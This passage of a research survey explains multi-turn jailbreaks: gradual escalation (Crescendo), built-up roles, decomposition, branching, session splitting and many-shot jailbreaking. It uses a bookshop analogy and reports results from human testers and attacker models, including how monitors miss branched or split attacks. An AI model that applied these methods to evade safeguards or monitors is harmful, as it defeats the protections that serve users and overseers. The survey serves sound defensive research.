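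These results show that the models were vulnerable to ordinary-looking questions. The reason is less certain, because Ren and colleagues had no access to the companies' safety data and inferred the gap between training and real conversations from the success of the attacks. They also report that o1's reasoning began with the need to follow OpenAI's policies and then set out how to fulfil the request. If the model had already connected the request with the policies, a lack of similar training examples can't be the whole reason it complied.

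### Requests that the model has to infer

A harmful purpose can be spread across a text so that no single sentence states it. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse when this happens. They presented 100 harmful requests, each either whole or in two to four incomplete pieces, and always ended with the same neutral question. In some versions, they hid the material among unrelated passages from books, with inputs up to 64,000 tokens long. Everything arrived in one message, so this was not a multi-turn attack, but a long conversation can also require a model to put the pieces together.

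Across fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, every reply was safe when the request was whole and had no other text around it. When the model had to infer the request from pieces, 55% of replies were safe. At 64,000 tokens, 95% of replies to whole requests were safe, compared with 42% for requests in pieces, so most of the gap existed before the researchers added any surrounding text. Length alone does seem to weaken refusals in some models, though. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of safe replies to whole requests fell from 100% to 55% as the input grew.

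Fu and colleagues then checked whether the models could put the pieces together at all by giving GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, harmless requests divided in the same way. It worked out between 95% and 100% of them at every length. In the hardest version at 64,000 tokens, it reconstructed all the harmless requests, but only 40% of its replies to the harmful ones were safe. Its ability to infer a purpose carried over to this form of input much better than its refusals did.

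The true refusal rates may be even lower, because the judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as unsafe. A confused or incomplete answer to a harmful request therefore counted as safe.

Two existing methods of safety training for reasoning models helped only partly. Before this training, a small model replied safely to 72% of harmful requests when they were made whole and 34.2% when they were split into pieces. Both methods raised the rate for whole requests to 100%, but the rate for split requests reached only 82.3% with one method and 55.0% with the other. Refusals of harmless requests on a separate test rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, respectively. The trained models refused much more often but still did not reliably recognise a harmful purpose that they had to infer.

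### Long conversations without an attacker

Refusals can weaken even if nobody is trying to defeat them. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, the company wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages give an answthat the safeguards should have prevented.

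The person in this example is in distress and has no plan to get around a refusal. The conversation has become longer than the common, short exchanges in which the safeguards work best. If safety training consisted mainly of short exchanges, this would be a mismatch between training and deployment that arises without an attacker.

Other explanations are possible. The model might lose track of an early warning sign as it would any detail in a long text. Its own replies might also contribute, since a refusal could look abrupt after dozens of warm and accommodating messages. OpenAI described the pattern but didn't publish a test that would distinguish these causes, such as a comparison with harmless tasks in equally long conversations.

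OpenAI has since reported progress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months later, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide. The conversations were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

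The 95% and the 50% must come from different tests, because a model that is 95% reliable can't improve by 50%. OpenAI gave no absolute rates for the 2026 results, so we can't tell how often the model still fails. All these figures come from the company's own evaluations. The 2026 improvement is what we would expect if earlier models had seen too few examples of gradually emerging risk, but OpenAI had revised both the model's training and its policies for the model. It still describes recognising such risks as a difficult, long-term problem.

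### Telling the two causes apart

If multi-turn jailbreaks work because of mismatched generalization, training on multi-turn examples of refusal should help even if the model's priorities stay the same. Clearer priorities should help if the cause is instruction conflict, even in a single-turn chat.

There is some evidence for both. In HiddenLayer's single-turn tests, models followed the system message more often when it included a reminder to ignore attempts to override it. The customer's messages hadn't changed, so the reminder must have worked by making the priority clearer. The picture filter is evidence for mismatch, since it changed the form of the request without changing the priorities. Ren and colleagues also found that training on multi-turn safety data made models more resistant to their attack but somewhat less useful.

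Training results are hard to interpret because each new refusal example can both show the model an unfamiliar kind of conversation and strengthen its general tendency to refuse. A fairer test would train two copies of the same model, one on multi-turn refusals and the other on an equal number of single-turn refusals covering the same harmful requests. If the first copy resisted multi-turn attacks better, the form of the examples would probably be the reason. Both copies would also need training on harmless conversations as long as the multi-turn refusals, or the first might learn to refuse in any long conversation.

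In the bookshop example, the first copy would practise refusing customers who try to get the ending over several messages, while the second would practise only with customers who ask for it outright. Neither would receive a new instruction about whether the shop or the customer comes first.

Models that write out their reasoning offer a rougher indication. Fu and colleagues sorted GPT-oss-20b's replies to harmful requests that had been split into pieces, using inputs of 16,000 tokens. At low reasoning effort, the model failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of cases and gave a warning but complied in another 20.3%. At high effort, these figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%. Mismatched generalization would produce failures to recognise the harm. A warning followed by compliance looks more like competing objectives, because the model has identified the problem and still helps. Fu and colleagues caution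 that written reasoning alone can't establish why the safer replies became more common.

Most attacks involve both instruction conflicts and the training gap because both affect whether the model refuses. An unfamiliar conversation weakens the tendency to refuse, so a weaker competing instruction can override it. When the bookshop customer asks the assistant to host a book club, the role makes a revealing answer more likely. After several turns of discussion among imaginary readers, the transcript also looks very little like a customer asking who did it. The most successful attacks in the 2023 tests combined a disguised request with pressure to comply. Even Gibbs and colleagues, who set out to isolate the effect of form, used prompts that told the model how to begin its answer.

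## The main kinds of multi-turn attack

Li and colleagues sort multi-turn attacks by how the attacker arranges a harmful purpose across the conversation. Sorting them by the cause of failure works poorly because most of them exploit both instruction conflicts and the gap between training and deployment. The scheme starts from a loop that all these attacks share.

### The interaction loop

Li and colleagues describe three parties. An attacker A writes the messages, the target model V (for "victim") replies, and a judge J compares the result with the attacker's target T. In the bookshop, T is the novel's ending. When the attack stays within one conversation, turn t consists of these steps:

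σₜ ~ μ(· | σₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁)

qₜ ~ π(· | T, Hₜ₋₁, σₜ)

rₜ ~ V(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}

sₜ = J(Ω(Hₜ), T)

The attacker first chooses a strategy σ by a rule μ, which depends on the previous strategy and the history H. A second rule, π, turns the strategy into the next message q. The target model replies with r, and both q and r join the history. The judge gives a score s to the material selected by Ω, usually the latest reply. The sign ~ marks a random draw, since a language model can answer the same input in different ways.

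The attack succeeds if sₜ ≥ τ at some turn t ≤ N, where N is the turn limit and τ is the success threshold. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 5 and τ was 4. The attack counts as one success whether the customer gets the ending at the third turn or the last, and as a failure if the customer would have got it one turn after the limit.

The judge is part of the experiment, and a real customer doesn't have one. Zhang and colleagues point out that in some methods the judge's scores also go back to the attacker and guide the next message. Such an attacker knows more than a customer, who has to work out from the replies how close she is to succeeding.

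An attacker can also run several conversations at once. The loop then has a shared state S, which holds whatever the attacker carries from one conversation to another. N limits rounds rather than messages, so an attacker with five conversations and a limit of ten rounds can send fifty messages.

### Four overlapping dimensions

Li and colleagues identify four parts of this loop that an attacker can use to organise a harmful purpose.

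| Dimension | What the attacker arranges | Methods (of 45) | What a monitor usually needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating dialogue | The messages, so that early turns change how the model reads later ones | 40 | The whole conversation |
| Refined strategy | The plan behind the messages | 32 | The whole conversation, including changes of approach |
| Branching conversations | Several related conversations, with lessons from one guiding the others | 8 | The related branches together |
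| Split sessions | The target itself, divided among separate conversations | 3 | All the conversations and how their results fit together |

A method receives a label only if that dimension contributes to how the attack works. For example, an attacker who writes five candidate messages independently isn't branching, because nothing learned from one affects the others. A second reviewer checked the coding and independently agreed with the first on 40 of the 45 methods. They settled the other five by going back to the original papers. Most of their disagreements were about whether the attacker changed the plan during the conversation or only beforehand, and whether a defender would need to link several branches to recognise the attack.

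The labels overlap heavily. Of the 45 methods, 33 have more than one label, and 23 have exactly two, escalating dialogue and a refined strategy. Escalating dialogue fits 40 methods, so the label does little to distinguish them, and Li and colleagues divide it further into gradual pressure, the shaping of context, and division into parts. The line between messages and strategy is also debatable. Li and colleagues give the Crescendo attack both of the first two labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues classify its strategy as fixed and treat only its messages as adapting to the replies.

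For each method, Li and colleagues also recorded how much of an attack someone would need to see to recognise its harmful purpose. They judged that one turn was enough for six methods, one conversation for 28, and several linked conversations for 11. They based these judgements on reading the papers, and the results aren't entirely consistent. A second table lists the same six methods under both one turn and one conversation, depending on which dimension it is describing. The survey's own experiments cover only escalating dialogue and refined strategy, because the team found no suitable code for controlled tests of branching and split sessions. Its conclusions about those two are therefore based on reasoning about how the attacks work.

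### Gradual escalation

Crescendo is the standard example of gradual escalation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a conversation that opens with a general question and moves towards the forbidden request in steps that refer back to the model's own replies. The researchers report high success rates on every system they tested, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's chat service and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They also built a tool that automates the attack.

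A bookshop customer might ask an assistant what sort of novel a book is and how the mood changes in the second half. The assistant mentions that an old friendship turns out to matter. The customer asks whose friendship it was, and then what one of the friends did because of it. She never has to mention the murderer, because each question follows from something the assistant has written.

This puts helpfulness in conflict with refusal, because a helpful model normally answers follow-up questions about what it has said. It also exploits a gap between training and deployment if safety training consisted mostly of requests whose purpose was clear from a single message.

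*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers some evidence of a mismatch between training and deployment. It examines a model protected by circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful output. Earlier work had found that this defence cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time.

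The comparison isn't controlled. The 3.8% comes from a different paper, and some of the difference may arise because each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and ten backtracks, in which the attacker withdraws a message and tries another. The automated scorer also sometimes disagreed with the researchers' own definition of success, so they ran five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a defence that works well against single messages can work poorly against conversations.

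Foot-in-the-Door takes its name from psychology, where Freedman and Fraser described in 1966 how people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Two papers use the term. *Foot In The Door* (2024) draws on the theory that people try to stay consistent with their past actions to explain why known jailbreaks work. It also presents an automated attack. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), which Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues study, describes an attack in which each turn asks for slightly more than the last. If the model refuses, the attacker adds an intermediate step or returns to the model's previous reply.

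The two attacks differ mainly in when the attacker decides what to ask. According to Zhang and colleagues, Foot-in-the-Door prepares its questions before the conversation starts, while Crescendo writes each message based on the replies. In the bookshop, a customer using Foot-in-the-Door would arrive with a list of questions about the setting, then the suspects, then the solution. With Crescendo, the customer would start with a general question and then follow up on any details the assistant revealed.

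The psychological comparison describes the pattern well but doesn't establish what causes it. A person may keep agreeing in order to seem consistent, but a model doesn't need that motive to do the same. In the *IHEval* tests, models followed a formatting rule less often after just one earlier reply had broken it.

A monitor that sees only one turn would have little reason to flag a question about a friendship, because detecting where the conversation was heading would require the earlier turns. But if the assistant names the murderer, that reply contains the forbidden material, and a monitor that checks replies could stop it without seeing the earlier turns. Li and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms limited to one turn are structurally insufficient. For gradual escalation, their argument applies more to detecting the purpose early than to catching the forbidden reply.

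### Built-up context and roles

In another group of attacks, the early turns establish a setting in which the forbidden request seems normal. The setting may be a role, a profession, fiction or a half-finished task. The requests don't have to become steadily more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues write that the model may already have accepted parts of the framing by the time the harmful aim becomes clear.

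The setting can also be a pattern of work. Suppose a customer says she teaches detective fiction and asks for a lesson plan on a Victorian mystery, with sections for the clues, the false trails and the solution. The shop's rule doesn't cover that book, so the assistant fills in every section. She then asks for the same plan for the protected novel. The format already includes a section for the solution, and the assistant has just shown what belongs there. Li and colleagues describe a method of this type that uses an analogy to carry the structure of a harmless answer over to a harmful one.

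Instruction conflict seems to be the main cause here. The customer has set a task, the assistant has accepted it, and leaving the last section empty would mean doing the task badly. Other methods in the group rely on the model weighting recent messages more heavily than older instructions, which adds a conflict between the shop's standing rule and the current task. The mismatch between training and deployment contributes when safety training contains few examples of a harmful request inside otherwise legitimate work.

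This attack is hard to monitor because the setting may be true. Teachers do write lesson plans about murder mysteries, and a monitor that inspected the whole conversation would find the customer's account consistent. It could detect that the account had become the only justification for giving away the ending, but it couldn't check whether the customer was a teacher. A broader observation scope therefore helps less here than with gradual escalation, where the transcript shows the movement towards the forbidden subject.

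In the survey, this group also includes the attack that Ren and colleagues built from ordinary questions about related people and events. The attacker doesn't need a false identity. The early turns collect true, harmless facts that make the final request a natural continuation.

### Division into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can also break the forbidden request into questions that the model would answer for anyone. Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in early 2024, using short conversations. The hand-written versions averaged 2.43 questions and never had more than four. An attacker can therefore spread a request over just a few messages so that no single message reveals its purpose.

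In the bookshop, a customer asks where the vicar was at nine o'clock on the night of the murder. She asks the same about the doctor and the widow, then has the assistant put all the suspects and their alibis in a table, which shows that one suspect has no alibi.

In the last step, the model itself combines the pieces into a reply that reveals the ending, and it could refuse at that point. If the customer drew the table herself instead, no reply would contain the forbidden material, and the judge would have to assess the collected answers, which is why the loop includes the function Ω. Li and colleagues count both versions as decomposition, although the second leaves the model much less to refuse.

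Zhou and colleagues attribute their results to both competing objectives and mismatched generalization, but neither explanation fits very well when the customer combines the answers herself. If every question is harmless and the model answers each one correctly, no single reply has overridden a refusal. The model has failed only if its developers also expect it to track what its combined answers reveal.

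Automated monitors did badly on these conversations. OpenAI's Moderation API, which checks text against content rules, flagged none of the conversations with the programming version of GPT-4, although GPT-4, acting as the judge, had rated many of them as harmful. The judges' ratings also conflicted on whether model-written questions led to more harmful conversations than hand-written ones. For Claude 2, GPT-4 rated 22.8% of the conversations with hand-written questions and 62.3% of those with model-written questions as harmful, while Llama Guard rated 13.7% and 8.5% as harmful, respectively.

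Zhou and colleagues read some of the cases and concluded that GPT-4 was better at recognising harm spread through a conversation. They also acknowledge that the final answers were sometimes vague or lacked important details. GPT-4 may therefore have counted some conversations that would have been little use to an attacker.

To detect this kind of attack, a monitor needs to see at least the whole conversation and has to infer what the answers mean together. Zhou and colleagues observe that people can easily guess when two unrelated questions serve one purpose, but that models at the time were poor at it. In later tests by Fu and colleagues, a model could usually assemble the pieces but often failed to refuse, which suggests that inference is no longer the only obstacle.

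### Changing the plan and branching the conversation

Refined strategy and branching are ways of searching for an approach that works. An attacker can combine either with gradual escalation, roles or division.

In the simplest strategy attack, the attacker plans a sequence of approaches and follows it whatever the model replies. Other methods use a search algorithm that favours higher-scoring approaches, or an attacker model that reads the refusals and reasons about what to change. In these methods, early turns serve partly as tests. If the bookshop assistant refuses to discuss the murderer with a customer who claims to be a reviewer, the customer learns that this role doesn't help and may try the book club next.

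The search gives the attacker more chances to find a conflict that the model resolves badly or a kind of conversation that safety training missed, so it doesn't depend on any particular failure. A monitor that sees the whole conversation has an advantage here, because a customer who claims to be a teacher, then a reviewer, then a book-club host is more suspicious than one who makes only one of those claims.

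Branching removes much of that evidence. The customer might start three conversations that share the same first few turns and then diverge. The assistant refuses in one, changes the subject in another, and in the third hints that the lighthouse keeper is hiding something. She drops the first two and starts new branches from the hint. Her final transcript contains no refusals and no changes of story.

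Anyone with access to a stateless interface can easily do this by omitting a failed exchange from the conversation history, so the model has no record of having refused. The backtracks in the automated Crescendo tests work the same way, although Li and colleagues classify Crescendo as a single conversation.

To recognise a branching attack, a monitor has to save the abandoned branches and connect them through their shared history or common aim. The pattern lies in which branches the attacker kept, so looking at each complete branch separately isn't enough. Li and colleagues count this as cross-session observation even when all the branches began as one conversation.

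### Division across conversations

In a session-splitting attack, the attacker seeks a different part of the target in each conversation and combines the results elsewhere, whereas branching keeps the whole target in every conversation. The bookshop customer could ask about the vicar's alibi on Monday, the doctor's on Tuesday and the widow's on Wednesday, each time in a new chat. The assistant would have no record of the earlier answers, and none of the three transcripts would contain enough to identify the culprit.

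Only three of the 45 methods have this label. One divides a program into separate functions and reassembles the code from the replies. Another uses different models to divide the task, answer the parts and combine the answers. In the third, an AI system that can use tools saves partial results in files or other stored material, and later steps combine them.

Mismatched generalization is hard to apply here, because in the purest version of session splitting no single input is harmful. There may be no conflict either, since the model has no reason to refuse a question about the vicar. Better refusals might stop a part that is suspicious by itself, but if a part is identical to an innocent customer's question, the model can't refuse it without also refusing the innocent customer. The weakness is that the model and its monitors have access to only part of the attack, so how much they can observe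 is a problem for the design of the whole service.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, combined the results across sessions, and claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

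The campaign combined session splitting with a false role, which fits the finding that most methods use more than one dimension. But the account comes from Anthropic alone and includes none of the conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether the false role or the splitting mattered more.

### A single message full of invented dialogue

Many-shot jailbreaking is a single-turn attack that imitates a very long multi-turn one. The attacker writes an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one forbidden question after another, adds the real request at the end, and sends it all as a single message. In the bookshop example, a customer would paste in a long script of an assistant giving away the endings of other novels, then ask about this one.

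Anthropic announced the finding in *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a post dated 2 April 2024, and explained why the attack had become possible. At the start of 2023, a model could typically read about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long essay. A year later, some could read a million or more, enough room for hundreds of invented exchanges.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested models from several developers, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2.0. On Claude 2.0, five invented exchanges had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. The researchers found that the relation between the number of exchanges, n, and the probability P of a harmful reply followed a power law:

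−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average of −log P over many requests. It is zero when a harmful reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly additional exchanges take effect, and K is the level the curve eventually approaches.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0 for a single request. One exchange then gives −log P = 4, or a probability of about 2%. Four exchanges raise it to 14%, and sixteen to 37%. If safety training doubles C to 8, the probability after one exchange falls to 0.03%, which would look like an excellent result in a short test. After 64 exchanges, however, the probability is again 37%.

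Anil and colleagues observed the same pattern in real training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made a harmful reply less likely at the start but didn't reduce α. Training a model specifically to refuse this kind of attack also did no more than increase the number of exchanges the attack required. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a higher α, so attacks on them required fewer exchanges.

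Models also got better at harmless tasks as the input included more examples, and this improvement, known as in-context learning, followed power laws too. This supports mismatched generalization as an explanation, in which in-context learning carried over to very long inputs but refusals did not. The attack seemed to become more effective when the researchers changed the labels that marked the two speakers. They suggest that the altered format may have been further from the safety training data, but they did not test this directly. Competing objectives could also play a part, since pretraining rewards continuing an established pattern.

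Real multi-turn attacks can use the same ability, because each cooperative reply becomes an example for the next. But the attacker has to get those replies from the model, and a ten-turn conversation contains far fewer of them than an invented script. The power law is therefore not a reliable way to predict how refusals weaken from one real turn to the next.

The two kinds of attack also differ in how much of the attack a filter can check before the model starts writing. In many-shot jailbreaking, the input contains the whole attack, and in one of Anthropic's tests, classifying and modifying the input before it reached the model reduced the success rate from 61% to 2%. In a real multi-turn attack, the model writes much of the text that leads to the final reply, so a filter can't check that text in advance.

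## Human testers and attacker models

A red team testing a model against multi-turn attacks can have people, a fixed script or an attacker model play the user. The choice affects what the test costs, which weaknesses it finds and how easily others can repeat it. It can also affect whether the model passes, because a person with half an hour may still jailbreak a model that resists nearly every automated attack.

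### Professional testers

Scale AI, which tests models commercially, ran a large study in which human testers attacked four defences, all applied to the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Li, Han and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, 2024). RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activity, LAT trains the model to withstand interference with that activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has started to answer.

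The testers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They used a chat window and had up to 30 minutes for each request, with no limit on turns. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started over. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if they rejected it, a third tester tried. GPT-4o then checked the conversations the reviewers approved. Most of the testers had experience testing at least three leading language models before the models were released.

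The researchers compared these results with six automated single-turn attacks. In the combined figure, a success means that at least one of the six worked.

| Defence | Human testers | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 |
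| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 16.5 |

The paper's main claim is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates. That is true of three defences but not of RR. DERTA also did badly against the automated attacks in Scale AI's tests. CYGNET is closed and the Scale AI team didn't run the automated attacks on it, so its zeros come from its developers' paper and aren't directly comparable with the human result.

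With that caution in mind, CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but human testers broke it more often than RR. A developer who chose between them on the automated results alone might have picked the weaker one.

The human testers could use several turns and the programs could not, so the study doesn't show how much of the human advantage came from ingenuity. Li, Han and colleagues found that 91.6% of the successful conversations on HarmBench took more than one turn. But nobody asked the testers to try a single message first, so some of those requests might also have succeeded in one turn. Other differences favoured the programs, two of which could use the model's internals. The researchers warn against reading the figures as a one-to-one comparison.

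The testers were less successful when the task required expertise. In a separate experiment, they attacked a model that had undergone machine unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. They spent 240 hours and recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 biosecurity questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, and the researchers suspect that attackers may need one to do better.

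Human testing is expensive. With 240 requests and four defences, the first attempts could have taken up to 480 hours, not counting second attempts or reviews. Li, Han and colleagues say human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and suggest this may be why most earlier defences had been tested only against automated ones.

The team published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 user messages, or about five each. Each conversation comes with the tester's main tactic and comments, and the time taken. According to Scale AI's page for the study, researchers must apply for access and may not use the data commercially. The team removed the models' replies and any sensitive or export-controlled material. The success rates in the table imply 685 successful attacks, so the published set omits at least a fifth of them. Many of the omitted attacks concern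 biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

Without the replies, the collection is less useful for testing other models. Suppose a bookshop customer asks in their third message for more about "the friendship you mentioned". If a new assistant has talked only about the lighthouse, the message makes no sense, and the attack may fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

### A classroom of testers

Most people who try to jailbreak a model are not professionals. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2026) reports on 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, who each had a two-hour session to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They worked mostly in Italian on nine tasks. One was to make the model reveal a hidden word. Another was to make it state falsehoods, which is closer to causing an ordinary mistake than to a jailbreak.

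The students produced 1,364 adversarial dialogues averaging about three user messages each, and 185 of them (13.6%) succeeded. This rate isn't comparable to Scale AI's rates, because the Rome study counted every dialogue separately, including branches of the same conversation, while Scale AI counted requests that could go through up to three testers. The target models also differed.

Unlike Scale AI's collection, the Italian one includes failed attacks, so researchers can compare techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues sorted the dialogues by how each attack was meant to work rather than by the kind of harm involved. Their taxonomy has seven families: impersonation and fiction, claims of special privileges, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. Data poisoning here means planting misleading material in the conversation, and it includes gradual escalation.

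Data poisoning succeeded most often of the seven families, in 17.2% of dialogues. Giarrusso and colleagues link conflicting goals to competing objectives and obfuscation to mismatched generalization. Conflicting goals succeeded in 11.9% of dialogues and obfuscation in 9.4%, while requests with no particular technique succeeded in 6.4%. These differences are weak evidence about the causes of jailbreaks because most dialogues used several techniques and so carried several labels, and because a single task, getting around an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48%.

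The researchers also tested whether the taxonomy helps with detection. Given the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreak dialogues, GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the dialogues as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when its instructions included the taxonomy. Every dialogue in this test was an attack, so the result doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would wrongly flag a harmless dialogue.

Results from human testers depend heavily on who takes part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract experts along with beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average entrant is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do.

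### Fixed scripts and attacker models

Using a fixed script to play the user takes the fewest resources and gives every model the same messages, but a script can't follow up on a hint or recover from a refusal. Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) at IBM measured the effect of these limitations in *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*. They put 100 harmful questions to four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2, and had a judge score the replies from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

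Direct requests scored 1.07 on average. A script that repeated one stock complaint after each reply raised the average only to 1.23, while attacker models that read the replies scored between 1.52 and 2.07 in conversations of up to five turns. Reading the replies seems to have mattered more than continuing one conversation. An attacker model that started a new conversation for each attempt, but could see how its earlier attempts had gone, scored 1.84, higher than two of the three conversational versions.

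Even the best of these averages is low, and the target models are now old. The researchers looked closely at one model, Mixtral, and found that the benefit of extra turns faded after three or four. Longer conversations also cost more to run.

Meta's GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) is an attacker model that reads each reply and chooses among seven known techniques. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) tested it on 100 harmful requests, with ten conversations per request and at most five turns in each. At least one of the ten conversations succeeded for 97% of requests to Llama 3.1 and 88% of those to GPT-4 Turbo. The success rate for a single conversation would be lower.

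Pavlova and colleagues want automation to cover known risks at scale so that human testers can look for new ones. This division makes sense for GOAT because its techniques all came from human testing or published research. The system can combine them in new ways, but it won't necessarily find a weakness that needs a different approach. The test may also have missed some failures because the researchers limited conversations to five turns, to fit the smallest context window among the models tested. That left few turns for an attack to recover from a bad start.

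*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker's work among several agents. One plans different approaches, another holds the conversation, a third scores the replies and a fourth revises messages that do badly. The system succeeded on 98.1% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 and, with a larger budget, on 96.2% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The main gain is broader coverage. Rahman and colleagues compared the texts of the attack plans and found an average diversity score of 0.702, against 0.278 for the earlier attack that used ordinary questions about related people and events. Plans can differ in wording and still exploit the same weakness, so this score alone is weak evidence of broader coverage.

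A test on a Llama 3 model gives better evidence. The model's safety training had included multi-turn examples from the work on that earlier attack. After that training, the earlier attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time, but X-Teaming succeeded 91.8%. Some of the gap may be due to the number of plans X-Teaming could try. Still, a developer who retested the model with only the earlier attack would have thought the problem largely solved.

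### Reasoning models as attackers

Models that reason before they answer can do much of this planning without a system of separate agents. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver had four such models attack nine target models. The attackers pursued 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations, with no human help after the start. Three other models scored the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

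The researchers report an overall success rate of 97.14%. This is the share of requests (68 of 70) that received the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, not the chance that a single conversation would work. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to only two of the requests (2.86%) across all four attackers, while DeepSeek-V3 did so for 90%.

The attackers varied almost as widely. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed the purpose of the attack, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. If it had been the only attacker, all nine targets would have looked much safer than they were. In any automated test, a low success rate may reflect a strong target or a poor attacker.

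Hagendorff and colleagues also sent the requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring replies, on 4.28% of requests, so the conversations made a difference. In another control, they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on some of the requests. Only four of 900 replies (0.44%) received the top score, compared with 2.31% to 7.89% in the main experiment, depending on the subject.

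They conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to high success rates. That seems too strong, because this control used only one ordinary model, and X-Teaming did very well with ordinary models in all its roles. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a reasoning model can replace much of the complex setup that earlier systems needed, which makes both testing and attacking easier.

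### People against programs

It is hard to say whether people or programs now make better testers. *The Attacker Moves Second* explains that the number of attempts before the first success is a misleading measure, because a program may need orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still finish sooner. Researchers also have no obvious way to compare a limit of 30 minutes with a limit of ten conversations.

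In Scale AI's study, human testers outperformed automated attacks, but those attacks were single-turn programs from 2024 or earlier. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated tester substantially outperformed human testers on a set of prompt injections. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the system is better than people in general, and prompt injection is a different task from leading a model through a long conversation.

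Programs have a clearer advantage in repeating attacks, though running the same attacker model twice doesn't produce the same test. The attacker and target models can both vary their replies, and one different word early on may change the rest of the conversation. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how often a failure recurs across independent trials. It also counts how many of six threat categories the tests reach, since a program could otherwise produce thousands of variations on one weakness. Fixed test sets remain useful for comparing models, but they can't reveal failures that nobody thought to include.

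### Testing before release and disclosing the results

Pavlova and colleagues write that developers commonly combine manual testing by subject experts with automated attacks, but have no standard procedure. OpenAI used expert testers to assess GPT-4 before its release. In April 2025, Kour and colleagues wrote that companies still did most of their conversational testing by hand, even though a human team can try only a small share of the possible conversations.

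An automated tester lets a developer check each new model against the same kind of attacker. *GPT-Red* reports that its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Developers can also turn successful attacks into training examples. Rahman and colleagues released 30,000 conversations for this purpose, but a model trained on them would also need testing with other attacks, as the Llama 3 result shows.

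Researchers differ over how much to publish. Li, Han and colleagues obtained permission to test the proprietary model and sent their findings to the developers of the defences before releasing them. Rahman and colleagues published their code, models and data so that others could build defences. Hagendorff and colleagues withheld the attackers' instructions, the harmful requests and the conversations, and share them with researchers only on reasonable request. Withholding this material makes the attack harder to copy, but outsiders can't check the 97.14% figure without asking for access.

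## How attack success is measured

The 97.14% that Hagendorff and colleagues report is a share of requests, while the 13.6% from the classroom in Rome is a share of single dialogues, yet both are attack success rates. The usual definition counts requests:

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ J(cᵢₖ, xᵢ)

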